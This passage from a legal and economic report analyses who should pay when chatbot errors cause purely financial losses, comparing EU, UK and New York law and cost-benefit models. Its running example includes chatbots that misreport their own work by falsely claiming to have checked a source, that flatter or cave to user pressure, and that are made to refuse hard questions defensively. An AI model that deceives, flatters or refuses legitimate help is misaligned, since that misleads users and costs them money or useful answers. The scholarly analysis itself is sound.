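The preamble also states that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took that view under the old law in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that bad answers likewise do not make a chatbot defective. The better view is that the AI system is the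 product and its bad answers are evidence of a defect, especially because the preamble makes manufacturers responsible for harm from products they designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour. Courts will probably decide the question in a case about an injury.

### How far national governments have got

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed theirs by late summer. Twelve countries had drafts, seven were at an earlier stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Someone in a country that misses the deadline cannot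 normally use the Directive directly against a private company.

Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, find that the national bills differ on matters such as pain and suffering, undiscoverable defects and the liability of distributors. Neither they nor Reed Smith lists purely financial loss among the differences.

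EU member states cannot go further than the Directive on the matters it regulates. They may have some freedom outside its scope, because the Court of Justice held in *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009) that the previous Directive did not stop France from applying the same strict liability to damage to business property. A government that wanted to make manufacturers liable for purely financial losses could rely on that ruling, but it would have to argue that the ruling still holds under the new Directive.

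### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, on fault-based liability for AI. Its main purpose was to make such claims easier to prove. If a claimant showed that the developer was at fault and that the AI's output caused her loss, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault influenced the output. The directive would have covered purely financial loss wherever national law did, so it might have helped a French claimant more than a German one.

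This would have mattered to the shop owner, who has trouble proving that a carefully trained chatbot would have stuck to its answer. The developer would have had to prove that its carelessness made no difference, and it might have succeeded by using test results in which the carefully trained version changed its answer 55% of the time. The shop owner would also have needed to show that the developer had broken a duty meant to protect her from this kind of damage. The lack of such a duty is her main problem in England, and the proposal would have left the same problem wherever national law recognised no such duty.

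The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 about reviving it. The socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. That Act lets regulators fine companies but does not give users a claim for damages.

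In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, includes Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, among those who see gaps in the law, so the debate is not simply between left and right. But the gaps that worry them concern AI agents that got into other organisations' computers during testing. A new directive written for those incidents might do little for people who received bad financial advice.

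### The Law Commission's proposals for the UK

Northern Ireland also has to implement the EU Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the UK still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers personal injury and some damage to private property. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reforming the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on replacing parts of the Act.

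The Law Commission's *Product liability* lists its main provisional proposals, under which AI systems would count as products, however people obtain them. Victims could claim for destroyed or corrupted data and for damage to property they use both privately and for work, and there would be a new framework for psychiatric harm. Courts could presume a defect where the evidence is exceptionally difficult. The list does not include compensation for purely financial loss. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

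The omission is striking because Britain's most notorious software failure caused largely financial harm. From 1999 the Post Office required the postmasters who ran its branches to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon produced false shortfalls. One fault, the Dalmellington bug, froze the screen while recording each attempt to enter a transaction as a new one. Postmasters covered the shortfalls with their own money, and many faced lawsuits or prosecution.

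About 550 postmasters won compensation from the Post Office by relying on their contracts, but they had no contract with Fujitsu. Wilde (2025), in *Horizons of pure economic loss*, argues that Fujitsu nevertheless owed them a duty of care in negligence, and that the law's sharp distinction between physical and economic loss does not suit software. His argument is persuasive for the Horizon software, which Fujitsu designed for postmasters and which directly affected their livelihoods. It is much weaker against the developer of a general chatbot, who has no particular group of users or kind of transaction in mind.

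Under the Commission's proposals, a future postmaster who became mentally ill because of faulty software could perhaps claim for the illness and the earnings she lost because of it. She probably could not recover the money she had paid to cover false shortfalls, because she lost it before she became ill.

### New York's ban on disclaiming liability

A proposed New York law, State Senate bill S5668, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), explicitly mentions financial loss. It would cover chatbots that stand in for human representatives or otherwise act as a business's agent. If such a chatbot gives a user materially misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information that results in financial loss, its proprietor "may not disclaim liability", even if the user was told they were talking to a chatbot.

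The proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, including a government body. Developers that license their technology to a proprietor are exempt. OpenAI would be exempt if a bank built a chatbot on a model licensed from OpenAI, but it could be the proprietor of ChatGPT, which it runs.

A ban on disclaiming liability helps only people who already have a claim. New York courts generally require a special relationship between the parties before they award damages for a careless statement. If the bill only removes disclaimers, a user without such a relationship would still lose unless she had a different claim, such as one under the state's consumer statute.

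The wording elsewhere in S5668 supports this narrow reading. A proprietor whose companion chatbot encourages self-harm "shall be liable" in some circumstances and is "strictly liable" in others involving children. The drafters evidently knew how to create a claim but used different wording for financial loss.

The bill could also be read more broadly. The clause on financial loss adds that "no such liability shall be imposed" if the proprietor fixes the problem in time, which suggests that the clause otherwise imposes liability. The next paragraph makes proprietors responsible for ensuring that a chatbot's information matches their own policies, product details and terms. New York courts sometimes infer a right to sue from a statutory duty if that right would protect the people the legislators had in mind and fit the rest of the statute. The New York State Assembly's *A00222 Summary* also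 describes the Assembly's version as a bill that "imposes liability".

The broad reading is plausible for a business's answers about its own products and rules. It would make the grant body responsible in variant C, where the chatbot misdescribed the body's own grant. The duty of accuracy would not help in variants A and B, because the chatbot was wrong about somebody else's grant, or in variant D, because the investor was never a user. If legislators want people to be able to sue, they could settle the argument by replacing "may not disclaim liability" with "shall be liable".

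A proprietor can escape liability by correcting the information and curing all or most of the harm within 30 days of learning about it. Air Canada could have done this by promptly paying Moffatt the difference in fares. Curing the shop owner's harm would mean paying her most or all of the £12,000. The rule would get some victims their money quickly, but it would do less to make companies prevent mistakes. Take the earlier example of 10,000 people who each lost £500 through chatbots, of whom only 200 complained. If one company had been responsible for all these losses, refunding the 200 in time would have cost it:

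200 × £500 = £100,000.

That is 2% of the total loss. The company might also owe money to the other 9,800, but they never complained.

The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222* (2025) contains the Assembly's original text, which covered only organisations with more than 20 employees and banned them from disclaiming liability "of any kind". The Assembly now lists an amended version, A222-A, as the same as S5668, whose clause on financial loss contains neither the 20-employee threshold nor the words "of any kind". S5668 reached the Senate floor in March 2025 but did not pass, and it returned to the Internet and Technology Committee in January 2026, according to PRIA's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*. New York's two-year session ends with 2026, and if the bill does not pass by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

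### Advice reserved to licensed professionals

Another New York bill, S7263, would clearly create a claim. According to the law firm Dechert, the version that reached the Senate floor in March 2026 would bar chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that the law reserves to licensed professionals such as lawyers, doctors and engineers. Users could sue for their actual damages, and also for legal costs if the violation was wilful. The chatbot's proprietor would have to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but this notice would not protect the proprietor from liability.

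This bill would cover the kind of complaint made by the business owner who is suing OpenAI over faulty confidentiality agreements. The shop owner's claim is less certain, because people can advise on grants without being lawyers. She would have to show that interpreting the grant rules for her particular refit amounted to practising law. The bill would probably not help an investor who followed a chatbot's share tip, since investment advice is generally regulated separately from these professions.

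AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* reports objections from industry and civil liberties groups that the bill could discourage innovation and lead to censorship, and finds the word "substantive" ambiguous. If the aim is honesty, a further problem is that the ban covers correct legal advice as well as wrong advice. A company's safest response is therefore to make its chatbot refuse legal questions, and people who cannot afford a lawyer would then lose correct answers too.

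The Senate amended S7263 in May 2026 and sent it to its Rules Committee in June, according to LegiScan's *Imposes liability for damages caused by a chatbot impersonating certain licensed professionals* (2025). A similar bill in Virginia failed in committee. Regulators can already act against some false claims of professional competence. Dechert cites a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission order that required DoNotPay to stop advertising its AI service as working like a human lawyer and to pay $193,000.

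### The federal AI LEAD Act

American courts usually don't allow product liability claims for purely financial loss. In *East River Steamship v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court refused to let companies that had chartered ships sue in tort over defective turbines that had damaged nothing but the turbines. It thought contract law should govern such losses. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would depart from this approach by treating AI systems as products and including financial injury in its definition of harm, alongside physical injury, property damage and psychological distress.

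The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. It would also restrict contract terms that limit this liability. The shop owner could then sue over the chatbot's tendency to give in under pressure, and would not have to meet the conditions in *Caparo*.

She would still have to prove a design fault and link it to her loss. A court might also hesitate to call a chatbot dangerous just because it could cost somebody money. Her best claim would probably be careless design, which avoids that difficulty.

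The definition of harm is also very broad. Cardozo's worry about liability in an indeterminate amount applies fully to a statute that lets anyone sue for any financial injury from a careless design. An investor who loses £10 million after following a free chatbot's advice could in principle claim all of it. Courts might limit such claims by asking whether the design actually caused the loss, but developers would wait years for the case law.

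### The rule for credit rating agencies

The EU created a narrower claim for purely financial loss in the credit rating industry. After the financial crisis, Regulation 462/2013 inserted article 35a into the EU's rules on credit rating agencies. An investor can claim damages from an agency that broke any of a long list of rules, such as those on conflicts of interest and rating methods. The breach must have affected the rating, and the agency must have acted intentionally or with gross negligence (very serious carelessness). The investor must also have reasonably relied on the rating in deciding to buy, keep or sell.

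The investor's claim does not require a contract with the agency or a duty of care under national law. Under Article 35a, courts must consider that investors may not have access to the agency's internal information. An agency can limit its liability in advance only if the limit is reasonable and proportionate and national law allows it.

A similar rule for chatbots might list a few duties, such as testing how often a model abandons correct answers and preventing it from claiming to have checked sources when it has not. A developer that was grossly negligent in one of these duties would be liable to users who reasonably relied on the result. Gross negligence would be easier to prove than fraud because it does not usually require dishonesty. A developer that tested properly but still made mistakes would not be liable.

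Article 35a also has weaknesses that such a rule would share. It leaves national law to define gross negligence, and the UK's 2013 regulations defined it as recklessness by an agency's senior managers, which is close to fraud. The list of breaches works because a specialised regulator supervises a small number of agencies under detailed rules. No comparable rules exist for the accuracy of a chatbot's answers about grants or taxes, so legislators would have to write them first. Ordinary careless mistakes, like most of those in the shop owner's case, would go uncompensated unless another law covered them.

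The table compares her chances under these laws in the two variants where they differ most, assuming the proposals became law where she lives.

| Law or proposal | A: free general chatbot | C: grant body's own chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | None: her loss is purely financial | None: her loss is purely financial |
| New York's S5668 | Poor: the duty of accuracy covers only the developer's own products | Fair, if courts read the bill as creating a claim |
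| New York's S7263 | Poor, unless the answer counts as legal advice | Poor, unless the answer counts as legal advice |
| AI LEAD Act | Fair, if she proves careless design | Fair, but mainly against the developer |
| A rule modelled on article 35a | Depends on proving gross negligence | Depends on proving gross negligence |

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a more ambitious reform in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning confident, plausible answers that contain subtle errors, misleading references or biased information. They think millions of such answers could gradually damage science, education and the facts that people in a democracy share, even if each answer does little harm.

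"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds only limited, sector-specific duties of truthfulness in EU human rights law, the AI Act, the rules for online platforms and the two liability directives. It proposes requiring developers to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open and democratic processes. The proposed duty draws on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on a 2013 German case in which Google's autocomplete had linked a businessman's name with fraud and Scientology. The Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be responsible for such suggestions once it knew they were unlawful.

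One objection is that somebody would have to decide what is true. A government with that power could use it against critics, and experts disagree about many subjects. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *United States v Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment protected a man's lie about winning a military medal, although several justices distinguished lies told to obtain money. Wachter and her colleagues answer part of this objection by asking for an open process instead of an official list of truths, but a court deciding a claim would still need a standard.

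The objection has less force when the question has a definite answer, such as whether the grant body's rules cover shop refits. It has hardly any force against the deceptive version of the shop owner's case, because a log showing that the chatbot never opened the official page is enough to disprove its claim to have checked it. A duty limited to what a chatbot tells users about its own actions would be much easier to enforce than a general duty of truthfulness.

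Even a general duty would not necessarily entitle the shop owner to compensation. The harm that concerns Wachter and her colleagues is mostly collective, and a regulator could enforce the duty with fines. The shop owner could recover her £12,000 only if the statute let users sue or a court inferred that it did. In Germany, section 823(2) of the Civil Code would require judges to ask whether legislators had meant the duty to protect individuals' wealth.

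A duty of truthfulness could also miss much sycophancy. The chatbot made a false statement when it agreed that the grant would cover her refit. If it had only called the refit a wonderful idea that was bound to impress the grant body, she might have spent the same £30,000, but a court would have struggled to find a false statement of fact.

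## What economic theory says about leaving these losses uncompensated

Economists do not assume that a developer has too little reason to prevent losses like the shop owner's £12,000 just because she cannot recover the money, because some financial losses cost society very little and companies have reasons other than lawsuits to be accurate. Economic theory cannot prove that liability would make chatbots more honest, but it identifies the facts that would decide the matter.

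### The standard model of care

Economists usually judge a liability rule by the total cost of accidents, meaning the harm plus what people spend to prevent it. James Palmer, in *Liability for Negligently Performed Financial Services* (1996), illustrates this with a landowner laying a water main that will do $1,000 of damage to a neighbour's land if it leaks.

| Spending on care | Chance of a leak | Expected damage | Total cost |
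|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $200 | $200 |
| $50 | 10% | $100 | $150 |
| $300 | 0% | $0 | $300 |

The first $50 is worth spending because it prevents $100 of expected damage, but the next $250 would prevent only another $100. In general, society does best if people spend on precautions until the last dollar prevents one dollar of harm. A landowner who has to pay for the damage will spend $50, while one who never has to pay will spend nothing.

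A company makes the same calculation but counts only the harm that costs it money. A chatbot's errors can cost its developer money when customers leave or when the developer has to pay damages.

### A million answers

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers about money and 5% of them are wrong. A fix costing $3 million would lower the error rate to 3%, which means 20,000 fewer errors. Each error costs the user $400. This is the private loss. Other people gain $200 of it, so the social loss, meaning what society as a whole loses after subtracting gains to others, is the remaining $200. The fix would avoid:

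20,000 × $400 = $8 million of private loss

20,000 × $200 = $4 million of social loss.

The fix is worth making because $4 million is more than $3 million. Without liability, however, the company will make it only if each error costs it enough in lost custom:

$3 million / 20,000 = $150.

That is seven and a half months of a $20-a-month subscription. A company is unlikely to lose that much each time it misleads a subscriber, and it would lose far less on a free user.

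If one victim in ten recovers the full $400, expected liability is $40 per error. This is too little by itself, and the company would still need to lose more than $110 in custom. More generally, a fix that costs F and avoids n errors pays for the company if:

n × (c + pL) > F

Here c is the lost custom per error, p is the share of victims who recover, and L is the private loss. The fix is worthwhile for society if n × S > F, where S is the social loss. The company's incentive is exactly right when c + pL equals S. If errors cost the company no custom at all, half the victims would have to recover:

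0.5 × $400 = $200.

### When one person's loss is another's gain

The best-known economic defence of the rule against recovery comes from William Bishop's *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982). Gómez and Ruiz (2002), in *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort*, explain it with a shop that loses sales because somebody carelessly damaged the road to it. If its customers buy the same goods from a competitor, the competitor gains what the shop loses. Making the careless person pay for the shop's lost profits would then overstate the harm and encourage too much care. Parisi and colleagues propose rewriting the rule so that victims could recover a loss that society shares but not a "purely private economic loss".

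Such transfers can be large. In September 2008, a Google program put a current date on an undated news article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy. An employee of a financial information firm found the article in a search and sent a summary to Bloomberg, which broadcast it without checking. The airline's share price fell from $12.30 to about $3 in 37 minutes, then reopened at $10.92 after the airline denied the story. Anyone who sold at $3 lost nearly $8 a share to the buyer. Gergen (2011) concludes in *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* that nobody was legally liable to the sellers.

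The shop owner's loss is different, because her refit used up labour and materials. If the builder's £30,000 price only covered what those resources could have earned elsewhere, society spent £30,000 to produce something worth £18,000, and all £12,000 is a social loss. If the price included £4,000 of extra profit, the social loss is:

£12,000 − £4,000 = £8,000.

Other bad answers mostly move money around.

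| The chatbot's mistake | Who gains | Social loss |
|---|---|---|
| "The grant will cover your refit" | The builder, if the price includes extra profit | Most or all of the £12,000 |
| "The tax deadline is 31 March" | The tax authority, which collects a penalty | Little beyond wasted time |
| "These shares are cheap" | Whoever sold the user the shares | Little directly |
| "You can claim the discount after your flight" | The airline | Little directly |

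The last example, which is roughly what happened to Moffatt, shows a weakness in Bishop's argument. Air Canada gained from its chatbot's mistake. If companies could keep such gains, they would profit from misleading customers, even though the money only changed hands. James Palmer makes a similar point about theft. Stealing a car is also a transfer, but without laws against theft, owners would waste money guarding their cars and thieves would waste effort getting past the guards.

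Other economists think Bishop's argument covers fewer cases than it seems to. In *The core of pure economic loss*, Dari-Mattiacci and Schäfer (2007) point out that an accident often leaves useful resources idle, and that a competitor can take over the victim's sales only if it has paid for spare capacity. They conclude that most cases of pure economic loss involve a social loss. They add that compensation may be right even without a social loss, because the victim may have paid for protection. This could apply to a subscriber who pays for a more reliable chatbot.

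Schweizer (2006), in *Tortious Acts Affecting Markets*, reaches a similar conclusion by mathematically modelling a power cut that stops one firm from producing. When competition is imperfect, as it usually is, the firm generally loses more than society, but society still loses something. In a fully competitive market, society can lose more than the firm.

These replies work best when bad advice interrupts somebody's business, for example by making a café close for a week to meet an invented hygiene rule. They say less about a bad share tip. James Palmer considers something close to that, a bank's reference for a company that wants to borrow $100,000. A $1,000 check always detects serious financial trouble, while a $500 check misses it in one troubled company out of five. One company in ten is in trouble, so the cheaper check exposes the lender to an expected loss of:

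0.10 × 0.20 × $100,000 = $2,000.

The lender would pay $500 more for a better check to avoid this loss. But the borrower's other creditors would receive the money the lender lost, so preventing the loss would not by itself justify spending the $500. Palmer argues that accurate references also direct money to businesses that can use it productively. This benefit is real, but nobody can measure it well, so the size of the social loss from bad investment advice remains uncertain.

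### The risk of too much care

If the fix cost $6 million, full liability for private loss would cause what economists call over-deterrence. The company would pay $6 million to avoid $8 million in damages, but society would save only $4 million, so $2 million would be wasted.

Denying compensation does not necessarily prevent the waste, because users care about the whole $400 and will protect themselves. Suppose a user can catch any error by spending $15 worth of time on checking. At a 5% error rate, an unchecked answer costs her on average:

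0.05 × $400 = $20.

Checking is therefore worthwhile. After the fix, an unchecked answer costs her only $12, so she stops. The costs to society for a million answers are:

| What happens | Fix | Checking | Social loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix, nobody checks | $0 | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| No fix, everybody checks | $0 | $15 million | $0 | $15 million |
| Fix, nobody checks | $6 million | $0 | $6 million | $12 million |

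Society would be best off if the company skipped the fix and nobody checked, but users with no right to compensation would all check, at a cost of $15 million. Full liability would reduce the total cost to $12 million, because the company would make the fix and users would stop checking.

Bishop himself recognised this possibility. Gómez and Ruiz doubt that it can help courts, because it depends on strong assumptions. The example supports their doubt, since universal checking would cost society less than the fix if checking cost $11 instead of $15. A rule that always compensated users would also encourage some of them to trust answers they could easily check, which is why Gómez and Ruiz regard the limits on reasonable reliance as crucial.

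### Information that benefits people who never pay

Bishop made a different argument in *Negligent Misrepresentation Through Economists' Eyes* (1980). Information often benefits people who never pay for it. An auditor can charge the company but not every investor who reads the accounts. If the auditor must also compensate all those investors for mistakes, it bears the full cost of bad information while earning only part of the value of good information. The auditor may then produce less information, so courts have to trade off the quality of information against the quantity.

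Suppose the chatbot earns its developer $5 an answer, while a correct answer is worth $20 to society. After the $3 million fix, society's net gain from a million answers is:

970,000 × $20 − 30,000 × $200 − $3 million = $10.4 million.

If the developer had to pay $400 for each of the 30,000 remaining errors, it would owe $12 million but earn only $5 million. Unless it could raise its prices, it would withdraw the service, and society would lose the $10.4 million.

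This argument is stronger for general information than for personal advice, because the developer can charge the one person who is likely to use an answer about her own refit. James Palmer builds a legal test on this difference. Under his test, an adviser would normally owe a duty of care to anyone it charged or could have charged, directly or indirectly, provided it could reasonably foresee how its work would affect them. Palmer counts the goodwill a bank earns by supplying a free reference as a form of charge.

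On that test, the investor in variant D would probably still lose, because the developer could not charge someone it did not know existed. The free user in variant A would do better than under *Caparo*, because the developer could have charged her and gave her free access expecting to benefit in some other way. She would still have to show that the developer could foresee how a wrong answer would affect her.

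### Leaving it to contract and reputation

Goldberg (1988), in *Accountable Accountants*, thinks courts need not choose how much protection investors get, because investors can buy protection themselves. A lender worried about a borrower's accounts can demand a guarantee or a bond. In the half century after *Ultramares*, nobody successfully sold a guarantee that paid out when an accountant had been negligent, and Goldberg infers that lenders did not think such a guarantee was worth its price. He also disputes Bishop's point about payment, because clients pay more for an auditor whom investors trust. The auditor therefore earns something from the investors' use of its work, and loses income if its reputation suffers.

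By this reasoning, users could get the $3 million fix without any liability. It costs $3 an answer and saves a user on average:

0.02 × $400 = $8.

A developer could charge $3 more for the improved chatbot, and users would gladly pay if they could tell that it was more accurate, but judging accuracy can be difficult. Goldberg's lenders were often banks and insurers that dealt with accountants repeatedly and could learn which ones to trust, whereas someone who asks about a grant once in ten years learns very little about how accurate the chatbot is on grants. Large businesses may test a model before buying it, and ordinary users can benefit from their judgement, but a bank's tests will not necessarily cover small-business grants.

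*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) considers contracts between AI providers and users. If liability fell on whoever could avoid an accident at the lowest cost, it would often fall on the provider, because users may be unable to recognise or correct a defect. But providers may not want a risk they cannot estimate, since they do not know how people will use their systems. Gabison and Xian therefore want contracts to divide the risk once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable when there is no contract. They also list sycophancy and deception among the behaviours that make an AI system hard for its user to supervise. Both make it harder for users to choose a reliable product, so contracts and reputation work worst for the honesty failures that users are least likely to notice.

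Insurance is another point in favour of liability. James Palmer notes that an adviser can usually insure against mistakes more easily than an ordinary client can. Goldberg calls it "bizarre" to expect accountants to insure banks. He has a good point about banks, but the shop owner has no comparable way to spread a £12,000 loss.

### What a negligence standard changes

The calculations so far have mostly assumed strict liability, under which the company pays for every error. Schweizer proves that a negligence standard largely removes the danger of over-deterrence. If courts require exactly the level of care that is best for society, and a careless company must pay at least the social loss, the company will choose that level. It has no reason to take more care, even if the damages for carelessness far exceed the social loss.

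In the example, a well-informed court would require the $3 million fix but not a $6 million one. The developer would make the $3 million fix and owe nothing for the remaining 30,000 errors. It would keep $2 million of its $5 million income and stay in business, so users would keep the benefit of the service. Bishop's two arguments are therefore much weaker against negligence than against strict liability.

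Even if developers are liable only when they are careless, courts may still require the wrong level of care, because a judge sees the victim's loss but not the gains to other people. Suppose a $6 million fix would prevent $8 million of private loss, but gains to others bring the net loss below $6 million. A judge who compares the cost of the fix with the private loss alone will consider a developer careless for leaving it out, and developers will start to overspend on precautions.

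Proof causes a different problem. Some economists assume that a careless company pays for all its errors, and others that it pays only for those that proper care would have prevented. Schweizer prefers the second assumption because it is closer to the law. The difference matters when few victims sue. If one in five recovers, expected liability is $80 per error. A developer that skips the $3 million fix would expect to pay:

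50,000 × $80 = $4 million for all errors

20,000 × $80 = $1.6 million for preventable errors only.

The developer makes the fix if it has to pay for all errors but not if it pays only for preventable ones.

A victim also has to prove that hers was one of the preventable errors. If she knows only the overall error rates, the chance is:

20,000 / 50,000 = 40%.

An English court requires more than 50%, so all 50,000 victims would lose, although the developer's carelessness had certainly harmed 20,000 of them. To succeed, a victim would have to put her own question to the improved model and show that it answers correctly. If a French court instead compensated every victim for a 40% lost chance, the developer would owe:

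50,000 × 0.40 × $400 = $8 million.

That is exactly the private loss its carelessness caused.

Legal costs can outweigh the benefits of liability even if judges decide every case correctly. The $3 million fix gives society a net gain of $1 million. If 3,000 victims of the remaining errors still sued, legal costs of about $333 per claim would use up that gain. Goldberg mentions an insurer that spent five times as much on defending accountants as on paying claimants, though he distrusted the figure. James Palmer accepts that courts should refuse liability where it would cost more to administer than it achieves. Claims over personalised advice seem likely to be expensive because they are hard to combine.

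### How the three honesty failures differ

The model's results are most encouraging for obvious errors. A user who misses a tax deadline because of a chatbot will probably find out, blame the chatbot and perhaps cancel her subscription. The prospect of losing customers gives the provider some incentive to prevent such errors, so liability only has to supply the rest.

With sycophancy, lost custom could be negative. A user who hears that her plan is brilliant may enjoy the conversation and come back, so the developer would lose business by making its model more honest. Whether users really behave like this is a question for experiments. If they do, and each sycophantic answer brings in $50 of extra business, expected liability has to reach:

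$150 + $50 = $200 per error.

The $3 million fix would then pay for itself only if at least half the victims recovered their losses in full. If courts halved the damages because users had pressed for the answers they wanted, every victim would have to recover the reduced amount for the fix to pay for itself.

Economists noticed a similar problem with human advisers. Gómez and Ruiz observe that a company will complain if its bank's reference understates its financial health but not if the reference exaggerates it, so a bank that answers only to the company will lean towards optimism. Only the people who rely on the reference have a reason to correct this. Goldberg admits that a client may want a "pliant accountant", but expects experienced investors to stop believing that accountant's reports. Flattery by a chatbot is harder to correct, because the person who enjoys it is also the one who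 later bears the loss. Months may pass before the grant body rejects the shop owner's application, and she may then blame the grant body or herself rather than the chatbot.

Deception loses the company few customers as long as nobody discovers it, but it may be much cheaper to prevent. Suppose a program that compares a chatbot's claims about its own research with its activity log costs $200,000 and stops 20,000 costly falsehoods, or $10 per falsehood. If damages were $400 per victim and one victim in ten recovered them, the expected liability of $40 per falsehood would be more than enough to justify the program. If users rarely discovered the deception and only one in fifty recovered, the expected liability would be $8, which is slightly too little. Doubling the damages, as Massachusetts does for knowing deception, would raise it to $16, which is enough.

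Over-deterrence is also less of a worry here. A false claim to have read a page has no value to anyone, so if developers try too hard to prevent such claims, society loses only the money they spend. A modest amount of liability could therefore do more good against deception than against sycophancy. However, fraud law can discourage developers from measuring the problem.

### Refusals, hedging and warnings

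A developer facing liability does not have to make its chatbot more accurate. It can also make the chatbot refuse difficult questions. Suppose it gets 20% of questions about grants wrong, one victim in ten recovers $400, and the developer earns $5 an answer. Expected liability per answer is:

0.20 × $40 = $8.

The developer loses $3 on each answer and will prefer to refuse. But if a correct answer about a grant is worth $100, society gains from each attempt, on average:

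0.80 × $100 − 0.20 × $200 = $40.

Refusing to give advice is attractive to the developer because it loses only its $5, while users lose the rest. The law adds to the imbalance because people who say nothing rarely owe damages for bad advice. Researchers can look for evidence of such defensive conduct in studies of doctors, auditors and other human professionals.

Warnings cost developers even less. If a notice under the chat box makes it unreasonable for users to rely on the answers, it might cut expected liability from $40 to almost nothing, and the developer would then have no legal reason to pay for the fix. Goldberg expected accountants to respond to liability by qualifying every opinion, until the qualifications became almost meaningless.

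Warnings can help users decide which answers to check, but only if they are selective. If the chatbot can flag 100,000 doubtful answers that contain 40,000 of its 50,000 errors, and users check only those at $15 each, they spend $1.5 million and avoid $8 million of social loss. Selective warnings also make the chatbot's answers less misleading by showing users how confident they should be. A court could encourage them by giving developers credit for warnings about particular answers but little or none for a permanent notice. The Hangzhou court's rule on timely warnings is a step in this direction.

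### The numbers that theory cannot supply

Every figure in the million-answer example is invented, and the conclusions depend on them. If the social loss per error were $140 instead of $200, the $3 million fix would save society $2.8 million and would not be worth making. If the developer lost $160 of business per error, it would make the fix even without liability.

Developers are best placed to learn some of these numbers. They can test how often their chatbots are wrong, estimate what a fix would cost, and compare how long users stay after good and bad answers. They are less likely to know what a user did with an answer or how much money she lost as a result, and nobody knows what share of victims recover their losses.

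Social loss may be the hardest to measure. Gómez and Ruiz say that for a single lost sale, a court would need to know whether somebody else made the sale, at what cost, and whether the substitute was as good. In the shop owner's case, a court would have to determine what the builder would otherwise have earned that month. James Palmer calls the best scope of liability "intractable in the abstract" and offers his test, based on whom an adviser could have charged, as an approximation.

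## Studies of how liability changes the conduct of human advisers

Nobody has measured whether liability makes chatbots more honest. The closest evidence comes from studies of auditors, credit rating agencies and financial advisers, whose carelessness can cause large financial losses without injuring anyone. Economists have compared how these groups behaved where they were easier or harder to sue, and have tested liability in a laboratory market.

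### Auditors' warnings

American states disagree about when a lender such as Ultramares can sue an auditor it did not hire. New Jersey's courts used to let people sue for negligence if the auditor could reasonably have foreseen their reliance, but the legislature ended this in 1995. California's Supreme Court had similarly narrowed auditors' liability in 1992. Both states moved towards the kind of rule that hinders the shop owner's claim in variant A, so their auditors' later conduct is especially relevant to her case.

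Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, studied going-concern warnings, in which an auditor reports serious doubt about whether a client can stay in business. Among companies in financial distress, those from states with stricter liability were more likely to get a warning. States differ in many other ways, so the researchers also looked at New Jersey and California after auditors there became harder to sue. Those auditors became less likely to issue warnings, compared with auditors of similar companies elsewhere.

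Auditors therefore respond to liability for purely financial loss, but it is less clear that their reports become more accurate. Suppose 10 out of 100 distressed companies are going to fail. An auditor with little fear of being sued warns about 20 companies and catches eight of the failures, while a more fearful one warns about 40 and catches nine. Lenders get one more correct warning but 19 more false alarms, and a false alarm can make a company that would have survived lose its credit.

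Gaver, Paterson and Pacini, in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, also found that state liability rules affect auditors. They used 3,107 observations from 1993 to 2004 of the reserves that private insurers set aside for future claims, and expected auditors to insist on more cautious figures in stricter states. But more cautious figures aren't necessarily more accurate, because a reserve can be too large. Al-Hadi and colleagues (2022) offer better evidence of accuracy because they link greater exposure to outsiders' lawsuits with fewer restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, although restatements don't capture errors that nobody discovers.

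### Rating agencies after the financial crisis

The US Congress made rating agencies easier to sue because they had given high ratings to investments that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, an investor alleging securities fraud can proceed by claiming that an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security properly. Carelessness alone is still not enough for such a claim, so the reform is closer to the EU's article 35a than to a duty of care. The Act also made it easier for the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to punish agencies.

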